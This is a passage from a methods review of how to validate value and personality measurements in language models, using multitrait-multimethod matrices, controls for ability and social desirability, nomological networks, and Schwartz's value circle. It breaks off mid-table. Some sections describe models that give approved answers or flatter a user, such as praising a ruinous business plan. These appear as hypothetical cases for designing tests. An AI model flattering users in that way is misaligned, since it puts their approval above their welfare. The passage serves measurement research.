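The researchers correlated scores on the two questionnaires across profiles, separately for each model. They wanted an average correlation of at least .60 between matching scales, such as extraversion in both questionnaires. That average also had to exceed the average correlation between non-matching scales by at least .40.

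| Model | Matching scales | Non-matching scales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 | .09 |
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction training | .00 | .03 | −.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the second requirement matters. Its scores on scales for the same trait, such as the two extraversion scales, correlated strongly, but so did its scores on scales for different traits. Either five or seven of the 18 models met both requirements, depending on which of two tables in the paper is used, as their figures differ slightly.

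This is the closest to a full matrix among the studies of personality and values, but it leaves out the third criterion. Serapio-García and colleagues compared matching scales only with non-matching scales from the other questionnaire, not with different traits in the same one. Both questionnaires also use ratings, and each profile kept the same introduction and answer options in both, so any options that encouraged high ratings could have affected both sets of scores. This may partly explain why different traits correlated at .42 in GPT-4o, since the five traits are only weakly related in people. The researchers considered the profiles too repetitive for a standard factor analysis.

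Because they saw a danger in checking one questionnaire only against another, the researchers also had four models write social media posts under 2,250 profiles and used a separate tool to estimate personality from the text. For matching traits, the questionnaire and text scores correlated at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

Posts differ from a questionnaire much more than a second questionnaire does. But these profiles described the intended personality outright, with phrases such as "a bit introverted", and often set a trait to an extreme. A model that followed the description in both tasks would produce a high correlation. The result is good evidence that these models can maintain an assigned character across formats, but we can learn little from it about a model's tendencies without one. The wide range of assigned personalities also makes the human figure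 a poor comparison. The later journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the claim of validity to some models under particular prompts.

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared two measures of moral foundations. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered the MFQ, which asks about general principles, and rated how wrong the behaviour was in 68 short scenes. Each model completed 200 runs, half of them with the MFQ first. The researchers kept 189 runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude, and used the five MFQ scores to predict the ratings of the scenes.

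The MFQ scores explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in most of the models' scene ratings and never much more than 10 per cent. In people, the figure was 17 to 38 per cent. Claude's purity score helped predict its ratings for every foundation, including care and fairness, but its care score did not clearly predict its care ratings. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models were hypocrites, because their judgements of concrete cases did not follow from the principles they endorsed.

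That conclusion is too strong for the design. The human figures come from differences between people, whereas these come from repeated runs of a single model, which are a poor substitute for different respondents. When the MFQ came first, Claude answered each of the 30 items the same way in every run, so its MFQ scores did not vary and could not correlate with any other measure.

A matrix across many models would be a fairer test of whether the two instruments agree. Nunes and colleagues used two instruments to measure several traits, but both instruments use rating scales, and the predictions cover only relations between the instruments. These predictions do not show whether matching foundations are more closely related across instruments than different foundations are within the same instrument.

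*Virtue Semantics* (2025) uses several measures to estimate how much importance Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 models give to one virtue relative to another. All the models were inconsistent to some degree across the measures. For models that were consistent enough, the researchers combined the measures and tried to predict which action a model would choose when virtues conflicted. Even the most consistent model's choices in simple dilemmas did not neatly match its estimated priorities.

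This design tests convergence and adds a comparison with choices, which the matrix does not require. But it is not a full matrix, because a single scale of priorities cannot show whether, for example, honesty scores are distinct from kindness scores across models. The mismatch with choices also does not show which measure is wrong, since the dilemmas are also a method and may have form effects of their own.

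Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a general framework that treats changes to the prompt as methods. They represent each answer as a point in a space, with axes such as economic and social opinion. Their paraphrase score is the average distance of a model's answers from their centre. If four paraphrases put a model at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the centre is (0, 0) and the score is 1, while if all four put it at (1, 0), the score is 0. The framework is meant for opinions and other matters of meaning, and excludes arithmetic and code.

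Sakhawat and colleagues call their table of nine metrics a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it does not cross traits with methods. Paraphrasing, personas, long conversations, translation and written reasoning all appear under one trait, instability. The other two traits, the position of a model's answers and the range of views it covers, are each measured by different methods. No two traits share a method, so the third criterion cannot be tested. The table also treats the three traits as independent by definition, although a matrix should test whether they are. A crossed version would measure all three traits with the same set of methods and correlate the results across models.

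## Ruling out ability, social desirability and general answering habits

Even a complete matrix covers only the traits and methods the researcher includes. Two tests of care in different formats could agree because models that read carefully score higher on both, or because some developers train their models harder than others to sound kind. To rule out such an explanation, the researcher has to measure the proposed cause too and check how much agreement remains after controlling for it.

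### Subtracting general ability

Suppose two ethics benchmarks correlate at .60 across models, and each correlates at .75 with general ability, measured as an average of scores in maths, reading and factual knowledge. If the benchmarks had only ability in common, they would still correlate at .75 × .75 = .5625, leaving only .0375 of the observed correlation for anything else to explain.

Partial correlation puts this remainder in proportion. Ability accounts for .75², or .5625, of the variation in each benchmark, which leaves .4375. Dividing the remainder by the variation left over gives the partial correlation:

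(.60 − .75 × .75) / (1 − .75²) = .0375 / .4375 = .09

A researcher can get the same number by using a straight line to predict each benchmark score from ability, subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones, and correlating the two sets of differences. Among models of equal ability, then, a high score on one ethics benchmark barely helps predict the score on the other.

With 25 independent models, the 95 per cent interval around the partial correlation of .09 runs from about −.33 to .47, so the benchmarks could still share something besides ability. A noisy ability score can also leave a correlation that a researcher could mistake for a shared moral trait. Suppose ability explains the whole correlation of .60, so that each benchmark correlates at .775 with true ability, but the researcher's ability score has a reliability of .80. The benchmarks then correlate at only .69 with that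 score, and the partial correlation is .23 instead of zero.

Ren and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with *Safetywashing* (2024), which found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score.

### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks cover abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover safety concepts such as bias, ethics and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure.

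They then dropped eight tests. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the mid-ranked one. On the other four, models' rankings seemed to depend on how well they followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these ask for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated rank correlations across models and resampled by model family to get confidence intervals. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference was only .04, which is weak evidence about ethics in particular.

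The researchers also analysed single answers, using 37 benchmarks that mark each answer as right or wrong. An item response model predicts such answers from a model's level on an unobserved trait, θ, and the difficulty of the question, *b*:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

A model with a trait level of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula twice, once with one trait for both and once with a separate trait for each. They held back a fifth of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

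| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in accuracy from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two ability benchmarks | .012 |
| Ethics and ability | .012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and ability | .016 |
| Two benchmarks for the same safety concept | .032 |
| Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones | .062 |

Ethics benchmarks thus shared a trait with ability benchmarks about as well as ability benchmarks did with each other. The small gain alone is not conclusive, because both versions estimate each question's difficulty, which can predict many answers by itself. But the last row shows that the method can detect a difference when two benchmarks reward opposite behaviour.

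The "ethics" group contains only two benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, a set of scenarios by Scherrer and colleagues. ETHICS has an answer key, some of it disputed, so more capable models can be expected to do better on it. The researchers kept only the ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, which have no obviously right answer, and it is unclear why ability should matter there. They tested neither the MFQ nor the PVQ. Their result is therefore mostly relevant to the claim that a model knows what people judge right, and much less to claims about how it ranks care against authority.

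The researchers also did not calculate partial correlations. They acknowledge that general ability may drive performance on many of the benchmarks, and suggest removing the largest shared component from every score before correlating the scores.

### Shared formats and wrong labels

A shared answer format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with coefficients of .275 and .138. The researchers used both predictors on every pair of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free text that has to match a set answer, and free text that another language model judges.

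These figures are hard to interpret because benchmarks that measure different concepts also tend to use different formats. A language model judged the answers in all but one of the refusal benchmarks, and in none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception was a multiple-choice test, and its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal benchmarks. That fits the researchers' explanation, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

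The evidence from bias benchmarks is clearer, since several give separate scores for race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than race scores, or gender scores, from different benchmarks. The average difference between the correlations was .72, a severe failure of Campbell and Fiske's third criterion.

The researchers devised a relabelling test to check individual benchmarks. It takes the average size of a benchmark's correlations with benchmarks for another concept and subtracts the average size of its correlations with other benchmarks for its own concept. A positive result suggests that the other label fits better. For example, if a bias benchmark's correlations averaged .50 with reasoning benchmarks and .35 with other bias benchmarks, the result would be .15, which favours the reasoning label.

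That was the actual difference for accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, with an interval from .07 to .23. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it stereotypes men or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score whatever the model's biases. As a check, the researchers applied the test to a benchmark of needless refusals. The difference was between −.62 and −.52 for three different abilities, which supported the benchmark's existing label.

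A researcher could use the same test on a questionnaire's care scale, with ability or agreeableness as the rival label. The test needs several other measures of care, though, because in a group of two, like the ethics group here, the average for a benchmark's own concept is just one correlation.

The members of a group can be labelled correctly even if they agree poorly with one another. The researchers caution that the parts of a broad concept need not correlate. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by combining five signs, including pulse and breathing. The score is useful even if a strong pulse does not predict good breathing. "Ethics" might be a composite of this kind, in which case a model could be honest without being fair. But if a researcher claims that one underlying tendency towards care produces the answers to every care item, those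 answers should correlate, and it is evidence against the claim if they don't.

### Model size as a substitute for ability

Controlling for a model's size (its number of parameters) instead of its ability scores would leave much of general ability in place. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 difficult tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of swapped objects. Scores on the tasks correlated at .64 on average, and still at .48 after Kearns removed what size predicted, using an S-shaped curve for each task. Size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Developers of closed models also often keep the number of parameters secret.

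An ordinary factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns interprets this factor as mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects a few unobserved capabilities, and these produce the scores, with some measurement error. This model gave two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent.

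The S-shaped curves seem to contribute more to this split than size does, because a version with the curves but no term for size gave nearly the same result, 41 and 37 per cent. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method, 1.16 against 1.47, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The thesis does show that the apparent number of abilities depends on the statistical model. A validation study should therefore try more than one ability score and check whether its conclusion changes.

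### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Self-report questionnaires have no right answers, so answering habits are a more obvious threat to their validity than ability is. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, mental health, thinking styles, values and other subjects, including the MFQ and a Schwartz value survey. Each prompt contained one item and asked for a single number, without specifying who was answering.

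The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, based on a group of items whose answers rose and fell together. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 47.1 per cent of the variation, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected by chance from 45 unrelated questionnaires and 50 models. The median questionnaire correlated at .73 with the component, sharing about half its variance with it.

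The 47.1 per cent figure applies to these summary scores, not to the raw answers to more than 1,300 items. It also does not apply to separate scales within a questionnaire, because the MFQ contributed a single number rather than one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Models could differ on the component and still have distinct profiles across these five foundations. But researchers who compare models' overall levels on such questionnaires may largely be measuring the component.

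To investigate what the component consists of, Plisiecki and colleagues first analysed the wording of the items. Answers tended to correlate more positively with the component when an item's meaning was close to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief", but wording explained only about 7 per cent of the variation between items. They then asked the models to answer again as a typical human would. Disagreement between models fell by about 61 per cent on average, with especially large drops on many items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to the items with the largest drops correlated at .86 with the component, though some of that correlation is automatic because both are calculated from the same original answers.

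The researchers also had three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rate 300 items on six properties, including how far an item concerns inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray someone (social desirability). For 289 of the items, the researchers could compare these ratings with how strongly models' answers correlated with the component. That correlation was .82 for "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" and −.74 for "I often act on the spur of the moment". Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with flattering ones. Each tendency remained when the researchers controlled for the other five ratings, and the link with social desirability was stronger.

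Together, the six ratings explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in these correlations from item to item. This figure measures how well the ratings predict which items correlate with the component, not how much of the component, or of the differences between models, consists of inner life and social desirability. The unexplained variation need not reflect some other trait, because noise in the ratings and in the models' answers would also lower the figure.

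The study included the Gavagai scale, a questionnaire with no real subject that its developers described as a "measure of nothing". Models' answers to it were far from random. On average, the first factor accounted for 27.9 per cent of the variation in its items, compared with 23.5 per cent for the MFQ and 20.2 per cent for the Schwartz survey. These figures are not directly comparable because the Gavagai scale has only eight items, but models can evidently answer consistently even when a questionnaire measures no meaningful construct.

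### Measuring social desirability

In testing, social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It is a serious rival explanation for value scores because developers train models on people's preferences between replies. A model may rate kindness highly because people approve of that answer, regardless of how it acts when kindness conflicts with another aim.

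Psychologists often measure socially desirable responding with a separate scale. Plisiecki and colleagues included one, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, and its summary score correlated at .91 with the component. This makes the inventory an imprecise control for language models, because the component also reflects how readily models attribute experiences to themselves, and adjusting for the inventory would probably remove some of that too.

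In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how much models change their answers to look good. Nine models played 50 characters with known personalities and answered the same questionnaire twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The effect size is the average shift in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. For example, if agreeableness rose by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect size would be 2. On an ordinary rating scale, the effects were consistently large.

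The researchers then grouped the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. Each pair contained statements about two different traits, and the model indicated which statement was more accurate and by how much. The two statements were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. Pairing the statements this way greatly reduced the shift, and the scores still largely matched the personalities the researchers had assigned. The balance between reducing bias and accurately recovering the assigned personalities varied by model.

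This method measures how far a model can shift its answers on request, which may differ from how much it skews them toward social approval unprompted. A model that already gives the most approved answers when told to answer honestly has no room to shift, and would appear free of bias. Assigned personalities reduce that problem because the researcher knows what the honest answers should be, but no such standard exists for a model's own values. The matched pairs, however, would carry over easily to a value test. "She stands by her friends" and "She treats strangers fairly" both sound admirable, so social approval gives little reason to choose one over the other.

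### Keeping different kinds of good apart

Questions unrelated to values, such as the grammar ratings suggested for the matrix, can reveal a habit of giving high or low ratings whatever the content. Suppose model A rates care items 0.6 points higher than model B. If A also rates the brightness of colours 0.6 points higher on the same scale, the difference on care probably comes from how the two models use the scale.

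This control works only if the comparison items are free of moral content, as *Value Entanglement* illustrates. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and described each in four sentences with progressively more grammatical errors. People's ratings of the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar were almost uncorrelated (.05), but the two ratings were clearly correlated in several open models, including Qwen2.5 7B (.46) and Gemma 3 27B (.40). Qwen rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

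Qwen's moral judgement affected its grammar ratings much more than grammar affected its moral ratings. Its moral ratings correlated at .97 with people's moral ratings and at only .05 with people's grammar ratings. This is encouraging for moral tests, but it is a problem for using grammar ratings as a control, because adjusting for them would also remove some of the moral judgement.

The researchers also found evidence inside three open models that moral content affects grammar ratings. They located a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished good actions from bad ones, and reversed the activity along it while the models rated grammar. The grammar ratings then agreed better with people's. The effect was present before the companies trained these models to follow instructions, so instruction training cannot be its only cause.

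Closed models did not show the grammar effect, but some showed a similar one for money. The researchers added a background object to each action, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked for the economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's answers correlated at .46 with its moral ratings. This result is harder to interpret because the models rated the whole sentence, and donating a kidney, for example, arguably has economic value of its own. The researchers also compared the answers with shop prices rather than people's ratings, so it is unclear whether people would have understood the question differently.

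### Controls, and the risk of removing too much

A validation study of a value test should include at least three kinds of control:

| Control | How to measure it | What it could wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Several tests without moral content, in more than one format | Skill at noticing facts that matter morally |
| Social desirability | Honest and best-impression instructions, plus a desirability scale | Care or honesty itself, because people approve of both |
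| Answering habits | Value-free items with the same scale and layout | Moral judgement that leaks into other ratings |

The last column matters because statistical control cannot show whether the variable being controlled for is a contaminant or part of the construct. Suppose two tests of care correlate at .50, and each correlates at .60 with a desirability scale. Controlling for desirability reduces the correlation between the care tests to (.50 − .36) / (1 − .36) = .22. These correlations could arise because training has taught some models to describe themselves too favourably on all three tests, in which case .22 is the better estimate of the correlation due to care. They could also arise because models that give care more weight score higher on the desirability scale, since some of its items describe kind behaviour. The adjustment then removes real differences in care, and .22 is too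 low.

Similarly, adjusting for ability will hide a real difference in values if the training that makes models more capable also changes what they favour, as may be true of the larger models in Kirgis's study. Whether to adjust depends on the claim. Reading skill can count as part of what it takes to know what people judge right, so a researcher who claims only that a model can identify those judgements may not need to adjust for it. To claim that a model gives care more weight than other models do, a researcher has to show that the difference isn't just reading skill.

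Researchers should choose the controls before seeing the results and report the correlation with and without each one. With a few dozen models, a few reliable controls are better than many noisy ones, because each added control makes the estimate less precise. Test design can also reduce the need for statistical controls. Pairing equally admirable values limits the influence of social approval, and simple wording limits the influence of reading skill. The most informative items are those where caring about the user and seeking her approval lead to different answers, such as a request for feedback on a business plan that will probably cost her her savings. A model that only seeks approval would praise the plan, while one that gives weight to her welfare would warn her.

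## Testing the relations that a theory of values predicts

A care score can pass every control and still measure something other than care. A theory of care provides a further test by predicting what the score should correlate with positively, negatively or not at all. A researcher can write down these predictions, which form a small nomological network, before testing any model.

### A network for care

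Suppose a questionnaire scores each model on ten values, including care, fairness and power over others. The researcher could commit to four predictions about correlations across models, with thresholds invented for this example.

| Care should | Reason | Predicted correlation | Refuted if the 95% interval lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with fairness | Moral foundations theory groups the two together | .30 or higher | Entirely below .30 |
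| Oppose power | Schwartz places concern for others opposite power | −.20 or lower | Entirely above −.20 |
| Be unrelated to ratings of how bright colours are | No theory connects them | Between −.20 and .20 | Entirely outside that range |
| Rise with how often the model warns users about ruinous plans | Caring about users should affect advice | .30 or higher | Entirely below .30 |

A weak correlation in a small sample does not necessarily refute a theory's prediction. Suppose a theory predicts that care and fairness correlate at .30 or higher, and the observed correlation across 25 independent models is .10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −.31 to .48, so the prediction could still be correct. With 100 models, the interval would run from about −.10 to .29, and the prediction would fail.

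The prediction about power applies after the researcher subtracts each model's average rating from its ratings, as is usual in research on values. Without this step, a general tendency like the one behind the 45 questionnaires could make nearly every correlation positive. But the subtraction also gives every model the same total, which creates negative correlations, as it would if the values competed in forced-choice questions. With ten equally variable values, the correlations between them average −.11, so a slightly negative correlation with power would not be evidence of a conflict.

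Some links from human research have no obvious equivalent in models. Uppsala University's *People’s moral compass is reflected in general elections* (2026) reports that people with high social trust favour the individual-oriented foundations, while people very willing to defend their country favour loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model has no country to defend, so a researcher would have to replace the second link or leave it out.

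### Why a network, and why it may not be enough

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that benchmark builders should draw up a nomological network before they write any items. The paper compares this approach with two others. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom considers a test valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick and Kane ask whether evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score, but this does little to help researchers work out what a word like "reasoning" or "morality" means. A network helps by defining a construct through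 its relations to other constructs.

Freiesleben's main example is reasoning. Theories of human ability predict that it rises with working memory and is largely independent of emotional intelligence. A researcher builds tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, combines them into a reasoning score, and checks whether the predicted correlations hold across all available models. If they don't, either the tests or the network of predicted relations must change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first because benchmark design is still immature.

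Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough to establish validity, however large, and the care network illustrates the problem. A model trained to sound kind would probably also rate fairness highly, rate power low and judge colours independently of both. The first three predictions would therefore hold equally well for "care" and for "wanting to sound caring", and only the prediction about warnings distinguishes them.

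Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so passing the test is at least necessary. If no such cause exists, a good match still partly justifies using the human vocabulary. This is a fair defence of using networks to reject bad measures, but it does not answer the objection that several constructs can fit one network. Adding links helps only if the rival constructs predict different results for them.

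### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory predicts a much larger network of relations between values. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-direction is next to stimulation because independence goes well with novelty, and it is opposite conformity. Benevolence and universalism are opposite power and achievement. People who give one value high priority should therefore tend to give its neighbours high priority and the values opposite it low priority.

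Multidimensional scaling tests the predicted relations by turning the correlations between values into a map. The researcher converts each correlation *r* into a distance, for example with the formula √(2(1 − *r*)), so that values that rise together are close. A program then finds the positions on a flat surface that best reproduce those distances.

Self-direction, power, conformity and benevolence are in that order around the circle. If neighbours correlate at 0 and opposites at −1, the distances are 1.41 between neighbours and 2 between opposites, so the four values form a square with its corners on a circle. If a habit of giving high ratings instead makes all four values correlate at .80, every distance becomes .63. Four points on a flat surface cannot all be equally far apart, but the program would still draw a map, and the order of the values on it would be arbitrary.

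### Models that produce the circle on request

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) compared models' maps of values with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, in which the values form a rough circle in the predicted order. Six models answered the 57-item PVQ, which covers 19 values, 300 times under each of five prompts and at two temperatures. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The others told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had made up, or as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers call this last prompt a value anchor.

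They rotated and shifted each map to match the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching values. A perfect match would score 0. These are the results for four of the models at temperature 0:

| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Made-up character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .92 | .32 | .53 | .25 | .23 |
| Gemini Pro | .87 | .71 | .42 | .39 | .11 |
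| Llama 3.1 70B | .61 | .45 | .29 | .37 | .10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .42 | .23 | .19 | .39 | .10 |

The value anchor gave the best match in nearly every case, although Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details at the higher temperature. The poor results under the basic prompt are only weak evidence that models lack the structure, because that prompt assigns no character. Its runs are repeated samples from one model, and they often hardly varied.

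Rozen and colleagues also found why anchors work. A model told to hold one value rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle slightly lower and the opposite values lowest. In most of the models, the ratings around the circle roughly followed a cosine wave.

That pattern is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose the anchor is at angle φ, the model rates the value at angle θ as cos(θ − φ), and the anchors are evenly spaced and used equally often. Across the runs, the correlation between any two values is then the cosine of the angle between them. Values 90 degrees apart correlate at 0 and opposite values at −1, as in the square. A short program using only the order of the values and this rule would match the theory perfectly without favouring any value.

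The result is therefore good evidence that models know which values tend to go together in people and can portray someone whose values fit that pattern. Rozen and colleagues similarly conclude that a model can produce a population of characters who each have a coherent set of priorities, but is not itself an individual with one such set.

### Having read the theory

A model could know the circle because Schwartz's work is widely published. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models knew four questionnaires, including the MFQ and the 40-item PVQ, in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. When asked which trait or value each item measures, the models averaged .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models filled in a missing keyword correctly in 39 per cent of items on average, and GPT-5 in 79 per cent. When told to answer so as to get a particular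 score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 1.7 to 2.2 points.

Memory explains only part of this, since anyone can guess that "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism. When models were asked to write out items from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their answers had an average similarity of .31 to the real items, about the same as the .32 for a general definition of the trait. But GPT-5 reached .56, so some models probably remember a good deal.

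A model that understands what each item measures and has read how the values relate can reproduce the published circle of values even if it remembers no item word for word. Rozen and colleagues also put all 57 items in a single prompt, so a model could keep its answers consistent with one another. But asking the two Llama models one question at a time only slightly changed how well their answers matched the published structure under value anchors.

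A harder test would present new situations, each in a separate conversation, that don't reveal which value is at stake. It would also help if researchers predicted relations that no published theory describes, such as which two values will conflict when a model edits other people's writing.

### When the scoring supplies the structure

Free text seems to avoid some of these problems. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that models often express different values in open-ended answers than in questionnaires. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) had 17 models answer open questions that put values in conflict, such as whether to follow one's own vision for a project or the team's plan. One language model split the answers into short statements of opinion. Another, which the researchers had trained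 for the purpose, judged whether each statement supported or opposed each value. Each tested model's score on a value was the average of these judgements.

The researchers compared scored free text with ordinary questionnaires and with ValueBench, which rewrites questionnaire items as requests for advice. With both questionnaires and ValueBench, nearly all correlations between Schwartz's values were positive across models, and subtracting each model's average rating did not produce the predicted structure. With scored free text, neighbouring values tended to correlate positively and distant ones negatively.

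They also examined four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as self-direction and individualism:

| Pair of values | Questionnaire | ValueBench | Scored free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and individualism | .21 | −.38 | .61 |
| Hedonism and indulgence | .30 | −.30 | .65 |
| Discomfort with ambiguity and uncertainty avoidance | .09 | −.17 | .65 |
| Benevolence and concern for others | .22 | .79 | .38 |
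| Average | .21 | −.01 | .57 |

Both figures are imprecise. Even if the 17 models were independent, the interval around .61 would run from about .18 to .84, and the interval around .21 from about −.30 to .63. The models were not fully independent, since six were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

The scoring model is a bigger problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that it does well partly because it has learned how values are related and applies those relations when scoring. If the tested model writes "I would follow my own plan", the scorer may count the sentence as both support for self-direction and opposition to conformity. The two scores will then correlate negatively even if the tested model shows no such conflict elsewhere. A simple check is to score self-direction from one half of the model's answers and conformity from the other half, with a separate scorer for each. If the negative correlation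 disappears, the scoring probably created it.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 791 blogs written by people and compared its scores with those from an established dictionary of value-related words. For each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two scores correlated at only .04 to .09. The dictionary misses values that a writer implies without naming, which may explain some of the disagreement, but these correlations are very weak evidence that the two methods measure the same values.

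Human annotators can build a structure into the scores too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) converts models' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Annotators decided which values each item counts for or against. Any item that counts for tradition and against self-direction automatically moves the two scores in opposite directions, so correlations between such scores are not an independent test of the circle.

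### Sorting statements instead of rating them

*Beyond Value Benchmarks*, the Q-sort study, avoids such scoring by having people and models rank the same 140 moral statements. The sorts from 35 people in 22 countries fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Twelve models each sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 sorts.

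The researchers then measured how closely each model's arrangement of the statements matched people's. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at .372, on a measure that rotates one arrangement to fit the other, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, at .176, on a measure that compares the distances between statements. Models that sorted the statements consistently did not match people better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated at .997 at temperature 0, but it scored only .065 and −.033 on the two measures.

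These low figures don't necessarily mean that the models' priorities differ from people's. The human arrangement comes from differences between viewpoints, but each model's comes from differences between its own repeated sorts, which may be mostly chance. Two Qwen models gave the same sort every time, so the researchers could not calculate an arrangement for them.

Comparing a model's average ranking directly with the three human viewpoints is easier to interpret. When each model at each temperature was matched to its closest viewpoint, the median correlation was only .143 and the highest was .332. Rozen and colleagues found much higher correlations, often above .80, between the average order of values and the human order. One likely reason for the difference is that averages for 19 broad values hide disagreements about individual statements.

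Prompt wording is another problem. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1's rankings under two versions of the prompt, each averaged over three sorts, correlated at only .099. Single sorts correlated at about .47, so averages of three should correlate at about .73 if wording made no difference. Chance variation between sorts therefore can't explain the low correlation, and a ranking that changes this much with the prompt can hardly match a human one reliably.

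### The structure of moral foundations

Moral foundations theory predicts two clusters, one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis's models showed only the second. *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* (2024) used a Norwegian translation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and found both clusters in people, along with support for five separate factors.

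That mismatch counts for less because the human structure is not settled. *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that fitting people's MFQ answers required seven foundations and a general factor that includes a tendency to agree. Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, gave the MFQ to 370 young adults in Pakistan and found two factors, which separated the relevance items from the agreement items rather than one moral concern from another. This result does not show that these young adults lack moral values, and a similar result in models would not show that models lack them.

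In a personality study by Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, items did not form the same groups in language models as in people. This is the closest evidence on how moral items would group, though moral items could behave differently.

### Measurement invariance

A comparison between models and people requires more than similar groups of items. The usual way to state the requirement starts from an equation for the answer to item *i*:

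*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the respondent's level on the construct, such as care. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is 0, the loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when ξ rises by one, and εᵢ is error. Measurement invariance holds if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group *g* they belong to:

F(*X* | ξ, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ)

Researchers usually test this in steps, each of which adds a condition:

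| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What it helps to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | Describing both groups with the same set of constructs |
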